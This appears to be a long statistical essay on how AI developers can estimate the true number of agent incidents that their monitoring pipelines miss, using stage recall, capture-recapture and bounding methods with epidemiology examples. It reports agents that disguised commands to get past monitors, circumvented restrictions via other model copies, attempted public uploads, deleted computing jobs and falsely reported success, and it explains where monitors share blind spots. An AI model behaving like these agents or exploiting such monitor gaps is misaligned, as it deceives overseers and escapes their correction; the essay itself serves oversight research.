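They recover the true totals of about 200 destructive actions and 600 false reports from the confirmed counts of 86 and 69. The losses of destructive actions don't look disastrous at any single stage, but together the stages lose more than half of them. False reports remain the larger category until the model reviewer reads them, so a developer who looked only at the filter's output would still rank the two categories correctly.

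Coverage and human confirmation rates are the same for both categories, so they cancel when the categories are compared. A developer who only wants to know which category is more common therefore needs good figures for just the filter and the model reviewer.

### Recall among the incidents that remain

Each stage's recall has to be measured on the incidents that passed the previous stage. Suppose that, of every 100 false reports the system covers, 20 are blatant and 80 are subtle. The filter passes 90 per cent of the blatant reports and 15 per cent of the subtle ones, so 18 blatant and 12 subtle reports reach the model reviewer. The reviewer catches 75 per cent of these blatant reports and 12.5 per cent of the subtle ones, which is 15 of the 30, a recall of 0.5.

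If the developer tested the same reviewer on all 100 false reports, the reviewer would catch only 25, because most of them are subtle. Using 0.25 instead of 0.5 in the formula doubles the multiplier to 17.4 and raises the estimate to 1,200, when the true number is 600. The estimate comes out too low if the reviewer is best at the cases the filter tends to drop, because its recall on all cases is then higher than its recall on those it receives.

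A simple way to avoid the problem is to insert staged incidents at the start of the pipeline and count how many pass each stage. Suppose the developer plants 200 staged false reports in monitored traffic. The filter passes 60, the model reviewer passes 30 of those, and people confirm 27. The combined recall for the stages after coverage is 27/200, or 13.5 per cent, the same as the product of the three conditional figures. The developer needs the separate figures only to find out where incidents are lost.

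With 200 staged cases, the 95 per cent interval for the false-report multiplier is about 6.1 to 12.4. Allowing also for chance in the 69 confirmed cases gives an interval of about 390 to 920 for the estimate of 600 false reports. The same test gives an interval of about 155 to 260 for destructive actions. The developer could therefore conclude that false reports are more common than destructive actions, if the filter and reviewer treat staged cases much like real ones.

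Recall at the last stage can also depend on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose they have time to read 50 transcripts a week. If 100 real incidents reach them, they can confirm at most half, and if 200 do, at most a quarter. The confirmed count could stay at 50 while incidents doubled. A developer can reveal this by publishing how many flagged transcripts nobody had time to read.

### Coverage that varies with the traffic

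A developer that samples sessions at random chooses the sampling probability, so it knows the coverage rate exactly, which is an advantage over the other stages. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview gives very different sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic. One monitor covers all outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, and 5 per cent of other extended-reasoning outputs that show signs of tool use. A second monitor, which also reads the prompts, samples 25 per cent of the exchanges in which common agent software takes an action, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02 per cent of all traffic. It also reads whatever the first monitor flags.

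An average of such rates can be badly misleading. Suppose a company monitors all of one group of 900,000 sessions and a random 0.2 per cent of another group of 100,000. The first group contains 90 incidents and the second 500. A perfect monitor would find all 90 in the first group and, on average, one in the second. Average coverage is 90 per cent, so dividing 91 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 101 incidents, when there are 590. Counting each incident found in the second group as 500 gives the right answer on average. But more than a third of the time the sample will contain none of the 500, and the estimate will be 90.

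Anthropic argues that its incomplete coverage probably has the same effect as a fixed reduction in recall, because the model is unlikely to exploit the gaps. That may be right about deliberate evasion, but a single correction works only if incidents are also equally common in monitored and unmonitored work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says that the cyber incidents behind the company's decision to raise its misalignment risk rating all happened in the traffic that was sampled at a rate of 0.2 per cent. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

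No multiplier can correct for traffic that has no monitoring coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs while working for an employee whose sessions the company neither logged nor monitored. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. They might never have noticed a false report of success in the same session, so incidents discovered through their damage are weak evidence of what else happens in unmonitored traffic.

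METR estimated that about 75 to 94 per cent of the agent traffic that stronger models sent through one internal OpenAI interface was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2 per cent of OpenAI's internal traffic from the coding tool Codex (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) states that these figures describe the system as it stood on 21 July. If incidents are equally common in the ineligible traffic, the coverage multiplier is between 1.06 and 1.33 for the interface and about 1.01 for Codex. Both corrections are much smaller than the one a weak filter can require.

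### What developers disclose about each stage

Outsiders can't yet calculate a multiplier for any AI company's internal monitoring. GovAI found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about how they monitor internal agents after the fact, and that neither had published enough to show how well the whole process works. GovAI wants companies to publish their coverage, detection and escalation fractions, which are needed to calculate the multiplier. These would be even more useful if companies reported them separately for each category.

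OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. In the earlier example, a filter that caught every blatant false report but no subtle ones would pass such a test even though its recall would be 20 per cent.

In Anthropic's Mythos Preview report, the first monitor flagged 96 per cent of one set of staged conversations but only 72 per cent of a set of single outputs written to show misaligned reasoning. A second stage discards 95 per cent of the flags from the monitor that also reads prompts. Anthropic tested that stage by adding five staged transcripts to a day's traffic, and the stage kept four of them. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for recall runs from 28 to 99 per cent, so the multiplier for this stage alone could be anywhere from about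 1 to 3.5.

Anthropic did not run the same test on the second stage for its other monitor. It also regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall. A change in the number of incidents that reach reviewers could therefore come from changes to the filters rather than changes in the agents' behavior.

Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but the later stages did not bring either to a reviewer's attention. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, and says it would have liked to see these cases too. That focus is a reasonable use of a reviewer's time, but counts from such a pipeline will understate ordinary destructive accidents even when the first monitor catches them.

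GovAI also asks companies to report how long detection takes. Delays temporarily leave incidents out of the count, which makes recent months look safer than they were. If reviewers confirm 60 per cent of incidents within a month and the rest later, the latest month's count must also be divided by 0.6. Finally, GovAI recommends making staged attacks resemble the real attacks a company fears.

METR has assessed Anthropic's evidence but has not measured recall itself. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public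 version made them think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says the company made no redactions and no conclusions changed.

Outside evaluators with more access could measure the stages directly. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitoring. The first claim is that monitors cover every internal setting in which the company uses its models, and testing it would measure coverage. The second is that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and testing it with staged cases would measure recall for that one kind of incident.

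## Using two detectors to estimate what both missed

The corrections so far need a recall figure from an outside source, such as an audit, a set of staged incidents or a survey of who sees a doctor. With two detectors that search the same records, we can estimate recall without one. If the detectors work independently, the share of one detector's finds that the other also made estimates the other's recall. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists developed it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turned up in a second catch.

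### From overlap to a total

Suppose we add a second detector to the monitor that catches a quarter of the 600 false reports of success. The second detector reruns the tests that agents said had passed, and finds 40 per cent of the false reports. If the two detectors are independent, the average result is as follows.

| | Rerun finds it | Rerun misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | 60 | 90 | 150 |
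| Monitor misses it | 180 | 270 | 450 |
| Total | 240 | 360 | 600 |

The developer can count the 60, the 90 and the 180, but not the 270. Of the 240 false reports that the rerun found, the monitor had flagged 60, or 25 per cent. If it also flagged 25 per cent of all the others, its 150 finds are a quarter of the total, which must be 600. In general, if the detectors find n₁ and n₂ true incidents and share m of them, the total is about

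N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it fails altogether when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version corrects for this:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Chapman's formula gives 596 in the example, so the choice of formula hardly matters there. But if one detector finds 10 cases, the other finds 12, and 2 of those are found by both, the plain formula gives 60 and Chapman's gives 47. With 3 shared cases instead of 2, the estimates fall to 40 and 35, so estimates based on a handful of matches are very unstable.

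The variance of Chapman's estimate is approximately

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))

For the false reports, this gives a standard error of about 51, compared with 160 for PPI++ with 2,000 labelled transcripts. Reviewers also read much less, because they only check what the detectors found. But the gain in precision comes from assumptions that are often wrong.

### Same incidents, same population

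Reviewers have to remove false alarms before applying the formula. If each detector also raised 100 false alarms, none of them shared, the formula would give 250 × 340 / 60, or about 1,417 incidents. Reviewers also have to match the two lists correctly. If they failed to recognise 10 of the 60 shared cases as the same incident, the estimate would rise to 720. False matches lower the estimate.

The two detectors must also cover the same population. If both skip the same half of the sessions, the formula estimates only the incidents in the other half.

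In Belgium, laboratories voluntarily send *Salmonella* samples to a national reference centre, and a smaller network of 38 to 47 laboratories reports its cases separately. Van Goethem, Van Den Bossche and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, matched the two lists by date of birth, gender and postcode. The centre had 11,017 usable cases, the network had 4,548, and 3,869 were on both lists. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 12,950 cases, with a 95 per cent interval of 12,823 to 13,077. By this estimate, about 1,254 cases were on neither list, and the centre had received 85 per cent of the total.

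As a separate check, the team asked all of the country's licensed bacteriology laboratories how many cases they had diagnosed in 2019, and 96 per cent took part. Their answers implied coverage of 83 per cent for that year, which agrees well with the team's other estimate.

The 85 per cent is essentially the share of the network's cases that also reached the centre, 3,869 of 4,548. It would be too high if laboratories in the network sent samples more reliably than others, though the survey suggests they did not. The narrow interval understates the uncertainty from matching. The team had left out records that lacked the details needed for matching, and counting them all as unmatched cases lowered the estimated coverage to 80 per cent.

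The total of 12,950 also includes only diagnosed cases. People who stayed at home could not appear on either list, so the overlap contains no information about them.

### When some incidents are easier to catch

The formula assumes that a detector is equally likely to find every incident. Suppose there are 200 obvious incidents and 600 subtle ones. Each of two detectors has a 90 per cent chance of catching an obvious incident and a 20 per cent chance of catching a subtle one. Within each group, the detectors are independent.

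| | Obvious | Subtle | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| First detector's finds | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Second detector's finds | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Shared finds | 162 | 24 | 186 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 600 | 484 |

The separate estimates are correct, but the pooled estimate is 316 below the true total of 800 incidents. The second detector found 186 of the first detector's 300 incidents, which suggests a recall of 62 per cent. That overstates its true recall of 37.5 per cent, because the first detector found mostly obvious incidents, which are also easier for the second to find.

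If the detectors have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high. For example, if the second detector catches 20 per cent of the obvious incidents and 90 per cent of the subtle ones, the overlap shrinks to 144 and the pooled estimate rises to 1,208.

Only one of the two detectors needs to have the same chance of catching every incident. If the second catches 40 per cent of each group, it finds 320 incidents, 120 of which the first also found, and the pooled formula gives the correct total of 800. A random audit with careful reviewers comes close to meeting this condition because it selects obvious and subtle incidents with the same probability, but it finds few of either kind.

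Otherwise, analysts have to sort the incidents into groups and make a separate estimate for each. They can group by any trait that reviewers can see in a confirmed incident, such as whether a false report was an outright lie or an omission. This is an advantage over the Rogan-Gladen formula, which would need a separate recall figure for each group. Some variation will remain within every group, which will usually make the estimate too low.

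Sorting made a noticeable difference in a study of road injuries in Bamako, the capital of Mali. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* (Sango, Testa and colleagues, 2016) compared four months of records from health facilities, which listed 3,587 victims, and the police, who listed 1,432. The lists shared 603 people, which gives an estimate of 8,512 victims in total. Separate estimates for each hospital or group of clinics that treated the victims added up to 10,322.

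The study also gives police recall by category, which American crash statistics lack. The police recorded 17 per cent of the estimated victims but 58 per cent of the deaths. Recall was fairly even across types of road user, at about 18 per cent for pedestrians, 17 per cent for users of motorcycles and mopeds, and 14 per cent for cyclists and people in cars. The cyclist figure comes from only seven matches. The pedestrian figure is also uncertain, since the health records list 704 pedestrians under one heading and 71 under another.

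### Dependence between detectors

Two detectors are dependent if one finding an incident changes the chance that the other finds it. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies based on French health records, explains that positive dependence makes the estimated total too low and negative dependence makes it too high. The review suggests that positive dependence may have affected many studies because the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also report it to other registers.

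If an alert from a transcript monitor prompts staff to rerun an agent's tests, the rerun will find many of the same incidents and few new ones, so the overlap between the two detectors will be too large. If staff skip sessions that the monitor has already flagged, the overlap will be too small.

A pipeline in which one monitor passes only suspicious transcripts to another is an extreme case of positive dependence. Everything the second monitor finds is on the first monitor's list, so m equals n₂, the formula gives N = n₁, and the first monitor appears to have missed nothing. OpenAI avoids this by also sending on a random 5 per cent of the records that its probes clear, so the later stages can find incidents that the probes missed.

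An analyst can't detect dependence between the detectors from two lists alone. The lists provide three counts (first only, second only and both), and the analyst needs all three to estimate the total and the two recalls, which leaves no data to test the assumption of independence.

### Three or more lists

A third list provides extra counts. Three lists divide incidents into eight groups according to which lists they are on, and the analyst can see seven of them. A log-linear model describes the expected size of each group:

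log(expected count) = a + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃

Each b applies only to incidents on its list, and each c only to incidents on both lists in its label. A positive c₁₂ means the first two lists share more incidents than they would if they were independent. Incidents on no list have no b or c terms, so the estimated number missed is e to the power a.

The full model has seven terms, as many as there are visible groups, so it always fits perfectly. The analyst has to assume that there is no eighth term for being on all three lists at once. Cormack, a statistician, called this assumption an "act of faith", according to Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*

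Jones and colleagues showed how much the estimate can depend on the choice of model. They used three lists of people in England with serious drug problems who had been in treatment, arrested for possession, or on probation in 2009–10. The lists contained 192,551 people altogether. Four log-linear models perfectly fitted the seven counts of people on each combination of lists, so there was no way to tell from the data which model was right. The models gave totals of 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000. Each total had a fairly narrow 95 per cent interval, and the intervals did not all overlap.

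One of these estimates is easy to check by hand. Among people not in treatment, 4,491 were only on the arrest list, 14,038 were only on the probation list, and 349 were on both. If arrest and probation were independent in this group, the number on no list would be 4,491 × 14,038 / 349, or about 180,600. Adding the 192,551 known people gives about 373,200. But arrest and probation are probably not independent, since people who commit one crime are more likely to commit another.

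The usual rule for choosing a model selects the estimate of 927,000. That would be 2.7 per cent of adults and more than three times the published figure, and experts considered it infeasible. Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, raised the best-fitting estimate to 1.6 million.

Jones and colleagues attribute much of the problem to referrals. Courts and police send people to treatment, so some people appear on a second list because they were on the first. Such referrals can create a three-way relationship that the standard model rules out. A good fit is therefore not evidence of an accurate estimate, which is partly why epidemiologists distrust the method. To choose a model, an analyst has to know how cases get from one list to another.

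Developers control how their detectors share information, so they can hide one detector's alerts from the people running a second check, which hospitals and courts can't do. They have less control over whether the same incidents are hard for both detectors to catch.

### Error rates without reference labels

Capture-recapture needs people to confirm each find, while latent-class models are meant to work without reference labels. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) points out that only an autopsy can diagnose some diseases with certainty, so medical statisticians had to find a way to assess tests without a certain diagnosis. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two imperfect tests could be enough if researchers used both on two populations.

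The model treats the truth as a hidden variable with two classes, incident and clean. If p is the prevalence, r₁ and r₂ are the recalls and f₁ and f₂ the false alarm rates, then

share flagged by both = p × r₁ × r₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂

There are similar equations for records that only one monitor flags and for those that neither does. The four shares add up to 1, so one population gives three independent equations for five unknowns. A second population adds three more equations and one more unknown, its own prevalence, which makes six equations for six unknowns. Three monitors on a single population also work, because they give seven equations for seven unknowns, as *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) sets out.

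For two monitors, the populations might be the sessions of two teams. The teams must have different incident rates, because otherwise the second team adds no information. Each monitor must have the same recall and specificity for both teams, and must flag a larger share of incidents than of clean sessions. The monitors' errors must also be independent of each other, both among incidents and among clean sessions.

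*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) reports mixed results from applying the method to two ordinary machine-learning classifiers. The method estimated one classifier's error rates at 10.1 and 45.3 per cent, when the true rates were 13.2 and 45.1. It estimated the other's at 4.4 and 31.0 per cent, when the true rates were 3.1 and 21.1, so it overestimated the second rate by almost half.

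Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Suppose two monitors each catch 90 per cent of 200 obvious incidents, but flag 600 subtle ones no more often than they flag clean sessions. The flags would look the same if the subtle incidents were clean sessions. A latent-class model would therefore estimate 200 incidents and 90 per cent recall, when there are 800 incidents and recall is about 23 per cent. No amount of unlabelled data can correct this. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about panels of language models. Because the models share training data and methods, their errors may depend on each other in any way, and without independence the flags give only a range of possible prevalences.

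### Do language models miss the same incidents?

Most evidence on shared errors comes from models answering questions or judging answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

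*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often judges err on the same items when choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It was 0.20 among five smaller open-weight models, and 0.07 between the leading models and the smaller ones.

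A formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for shared errors shows what such correlations would do to capture-recapture. If two monitors have miss rates q₁ and q₂ and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

share missed by both = q₁ × q₂ + ρ × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂))

The table applies it to the 600 false reports, with two monitors whose recalls are 25 and 40 per cent.

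| Correlation | Shared finds | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Truly missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 600 | 270 | 270 |
| 0.07 | 69 | 522 | 201 | 279 |
| 0.20 | 85 | 421 | 117 | 295 |
| 0.56 | 131 | 274 | 16 | 341 |

At a correlation of 0.56, the developer would conclude that 16 false reports had escaped both monitors, when 341 had. Even a correlation of 0.20 makes the estimated total 30 per cent too low.

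These correlations may not apply to monitors. Choosing the better of two responses is a different task from spotting an incident, and some of the errors that Hossain and colleagues measured may be mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose 4 per cent of the labels were wrong, and each leading judge independently made real mistakes on 4 per cent of the items. The judges' measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.46, because each wrong label would count as an error for nearly every judge. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report that test for the smaller models, which make many more mistakes of their own.

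Direct evidence on safety monitors is more encouraging. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard both missed 163 of 344 test requests, compared with 149 expected if their misses were independent. The monitors in another pair both missed 190, compared with 192 expected. Chance could explain both differences. These were 2 of the 21 pairs tested, so other pairs may share many more misses, but near-independence is evidently possible.

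Taking the second monitor from a different company or model family, as is often suggested, may improve the estimate only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, using small classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In the false-report example, that would raise the estimate from 340 to 387, still far below 600.

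Choosing a different model family also did little to reduce shared errors. With one kind of classifier, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The models' own error rates mattered more. The most accurate second monitor is therefore usually the best choice for catching more incidents, but a weaker one that makes different mistakes may be better for estimating what both monitors missed.

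Running the same model twice does not provide a second detector, because both runs will tend to miss the same transcripts. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can even raise the miss rate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that a majority vote recovers the truth only if the model is right more often than not on both positive and negative items. If a monitor has a 25 per cent chance of flagging any given false report and reads each transcript five times, with independent results, only about 10 per cent of false reports will get three or more flags.

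Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without labels. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because each has accepted the false one. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

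For pairs of language-model monitors, a capture-recapture estimate is probably a lower limit on the true number of incidents. It is still more informative than the number of incidents that at least one monitor found, which is never higher. Developers with a labelled set of incidents can measure how often both monitors miss the same ones, but they can also use that set to measure recall directly.

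### A second detector of a different kind

The best detector to pair with a monitor that reads text may be one that doesn't. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested this on a related problem, counting AI agents' actions that are missing from their logs.

Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in each run. The program making the requests kept one log of the actions, and the system receiving the requests kept another. During each run, Theodoro shut down both log-forwarding programs at the same time for 15 to 45 seconds. A third record came from the system's final state, such as changed database entries and sent messages. It missed about 40 per cent of actions, mostly because later actions had overwritten or undone them.

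With only the two logs, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. The logs had lost the same actions in the same outages, so they overlapped too well. Theodoro then merged the two logs into one list and compared it with the final state. The interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. (Another 23 runs had technical faults. Counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300, just under 90 per cent.)

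The final state worked because it was unrelated to the outages. It showed 59.6 per cent of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4 per cent of the rest, so on average, whether it showed an action was almost exactly independent of whether both logs had lost it.

It also failed without warning when Theodoro broke that condition. In a simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose a record if the final state couldn't show the action. The interval then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, but it was hardly any wider than before. Poor matching also reduced this coverage, which fell from 95 to 40 per cent in one environment when Theodoro matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier.

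Developers could apply the same idea to incidents by comparing a transcript monitor's flags for destructive actions with a list of files that disappeared between two backups, and its flags for false reports with the results of rerun tests. Neither check depends on how the agent described its work. There may be no comparable check for deliberate underperformance, because the final result looks like an honest failure.

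### OpenAI's March 2026 disclosure

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, and it read everything an agent had seen, done and written in its reasoning. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from local or custom-built setups. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

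Of tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 drew a moderate-severity alert and none drew one at the highest level. If there were 30 million sessions, that would be one moderate alert per 30,000. Agents disguised commands to get past monitors, called other copies of a model to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not detected any real case of sabotage or deliberate underperformance. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and others they had not reported.

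That last fact amounts to a two-list estimate, with the monitor's flags as one list and the employees' reports as the other. Every report was also on the monitor's list, so m equals n₂, the estimated total equals the number of incidents the monitor caught, and the monitor's estimated recall is 100 per cent.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports. The 95 per cent interval for recall would run from 69 to 100 per cent if there were 10 reports, and from 96 to 100 per cent if there were 100.

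The main weakness of this estimate is that it covers only cases employees can notice, as GovAI's criticism of the disclosure implies. More reports would not fix this. Suppose the monitor caught all of 1,000 conspicuous incidents but only 300 of 3,000 subtle ones, and employees reported 50 of the conspicuous incidents and none of the subtle ones. The formula gives 1,300 × 50 / 50 = 1,300 incidents, when there were 4,000. The monitor's recall would be about 33 per cent, even though it had flagged everything that employees reported.

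Employees probably notice a deleted folder or a blocked upload much more often than a false report of success, because a false report works only if they believe it. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the monitor rarely misses conspicuous misbehaviour, but almost no evidence about how often it misses deception. OpenAI did not present the comparison as a measured miss rate, and acknowledged that it could not yet measure one confidently on real traffic.

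OpenAI may already have the data for a better estimate. A member of its monitoring team has said the company checks every session several times with different monitors, including older models. If it published how many confirmed incidents each monitor found and how many each pair both found, outsiders could calculate a two-list estimate for each category. That estimate would probably still be too low, because the monitors come from the same company and read the same text.

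## Bounding a rate when the miss rate is unknown

All the corrections so far need evidence about misses, such as an audit sample, realistic staged cases or an independent second detector. A developer may have none of these for the rarest and most serious incidents. It can still work out which incident rates are compatible with its flags if it states what it assumes about recall.

### When the monitor flags nothing

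Suppose a monitor reads n records and flags none of them. If a share p of the records contain an incident, and the monitor catches each incident with probability r, then each record has a chance p × r of drawing a flag. The chance that none of the n records does is

(1 − p × r)^n, or roughly e^(−n × p × r)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so n × p × r = 3, and

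upper bound on p = 3 / (n × r)

With perfect recall, this becomes 3/n, the "rule of three" that medical researchers use when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. The table gives the bound when none of a million transcripts is flagged.

| Recall | Upper bound, incidents per million |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
| Possibly zero | None |

The last row matters most for serious incidents. If the monitor might be unable to recognise a kind of incident, a million unflagged transcripts are compatible with any rate of that incident. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero.

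The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. If a drug trial with 300 patients finds no cases of a side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 100, even if the drug never causes it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that when regulators use this bound to assign frequencies, some unobserved side effects can look more common than they are.

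*REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, which sets out the plan for a national COVID-19 survey in England, assumed that home swabs would detect 65 per cent of infections, a recall of 0.65. If 476 tests in a local authority found no positives, the survey would rule out a prevalence above 1.2 per cent. The formula above gives a lower limit of 3 / (476 × 0.65), or just under 1 per cent. The survey's figure is consistent with allowing a 2.5 per cent chance of error instead of 5 per cent, which changes the 3 in the formula to 3.7.

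Vets who have to show that a region is free of a cattle disease turn the question round. As Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in a review of methods for showing that an infection is absent, vets choose a low prevalence that would still matter and calculate the chance that testing would have found at least one case:

1 − (1 − p × r)^n

Suppose a developer would be worried by a rate of one severe incident in 100,000 sessions. Over a million sessions at that rate, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 would almost certainly flag at least one incident. With a recall of 0.1, the chance of a flag is only 63 per cent, so finding nothing would not be surprising.

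The same method applies to OpenAI's count of zero alerts at the highest severity. If the monitor read 30 million sessions, the upper bound is about 0.1 incidents per million at a recall of 0.9, 1 per million at 0.1, and 10 per million at 0.01. Recall here is the chance that the monitor both detects an incident and gives it the top rating, because an incident rated moderate would leave the count at zero. According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI reserves that rating for rare, high-stakes behaviour such as coherent scheming. With no confirmed real cases, nobody can measure the monitor's recall for such behaviour on real traffic. A reader who is confident, on grounds other than the count, that recall is at least 0.1 can conclude that such behaviour is very rare in these sessions.

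### Reporting the whole range

The same approach works when there are some flags. In the running example, reviewers confirm 150 false reports of success. If the developer knows only that the monitor's recall for them is between 0.1 and 0.5, the true number is between 300 (150/0.5) and 1,500 (150/0.1). Economists call this partial identification. The analyst makes only believable assumptions and reports every answer that the data and those assumptions allow.

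Even a wide range like this can be enough to show which of two behaviors is more common. The monitor also caught 180 destructive actions. If its recall for those is at least 0.7, there were between 180 and 257 of them. That whole range is below the one for false reports, so false reports are more common. Neither range accounts for chance variation in the counts. If recall for false reports could be as high as 0.8, their range would start at 188, and we could no longer tell which is more common.

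Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied the method early in the pandemic, when few people had been tested and doctors mostly chose people with symptoms. By 6 April, New York State had tested 1.7 per cent of its population, and 40.8 per cent of those people were positive. Manski and Molinari assumed that positive results were always right and that between 10 and 40 per cent of people with negative results were really infected. At least

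0.017 × (0.408 + 0.1 × 0.592) = 0.8 per cent

of the population had therefore been infected. Without an assumption about the untested, the upper limit would be over 99 per cent. They added one that is hard to dispute, that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. The upper limit then became the highest possible rate among the tested:

0.408 + 0.4 × 0.592 = 64.5 per cent

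The range was 0.1 to 51.7 per cent for Illinois and 0.3 to 51.0 per cent for Italy. Even ranges this wide were of some use. In Italy, 12.5 per cent of people with confirmed infections had died, but the bounds implied that at most 8.6 per cent of all infected people had died.

More data of the same kind hardly narrowed the range. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) reports that by 24 April the range for New York was still 1.7 to 61.8 per cent. It was wide because too little was known about untested people and the accuracy of the test, and testing more patients of the same sort added little information about either.

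The bounds also depend on which measure of test accuracy is assumed. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, pointed out that assuming up to 40 per cent of negative results could be wrong keeps the upper limit at 40 per cent or higher, even if every test comes back negative. For Illinois in mid-March, that assumption also implied that the test caught only 20 to 50 per cent of infections, far less than medical studies suggested. Stoye instead assumed that the test caught 70 to 95 per cent of infections (its recall), which lowered the upper limit for Italy on 24 April from 47.1 to 16.9 per cent.

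Developers could easily make the mistake that Stoye criticised. If they assume that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of unflagged transcripts contain an incident, they fix most of the answer in advance, even though the range sounds cautious. It is better to assume a range for recall and use the flags to calculate bounds on the incident rate.

Stronger assumptions narrow the range further. Stoye also calculated limits assuming that infected people had at least two, or at least five, times the odds of being tested that uninfected people had. In *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024) modelled how the share of positive tests changed from day to day as states tested more people. They assumed that daily changes in testing were unrelated to changes in infection, and used the pattern to predict the share of tests that would be positive if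 everybody were tested.

| Assumptions for New York, 6 or 7 April 2020 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Manski and Molinari | 0.8% | 64.5% |
| Stoye, recall of 70 to 95% | 0.7% | 58.3% |
| Stoye, infected people at least twice the odds of a test | 0.7% | 41.4% |
| Stoye, infected people at least five times the odds | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Benatia and colleagues | 3.3% | 17.1% |

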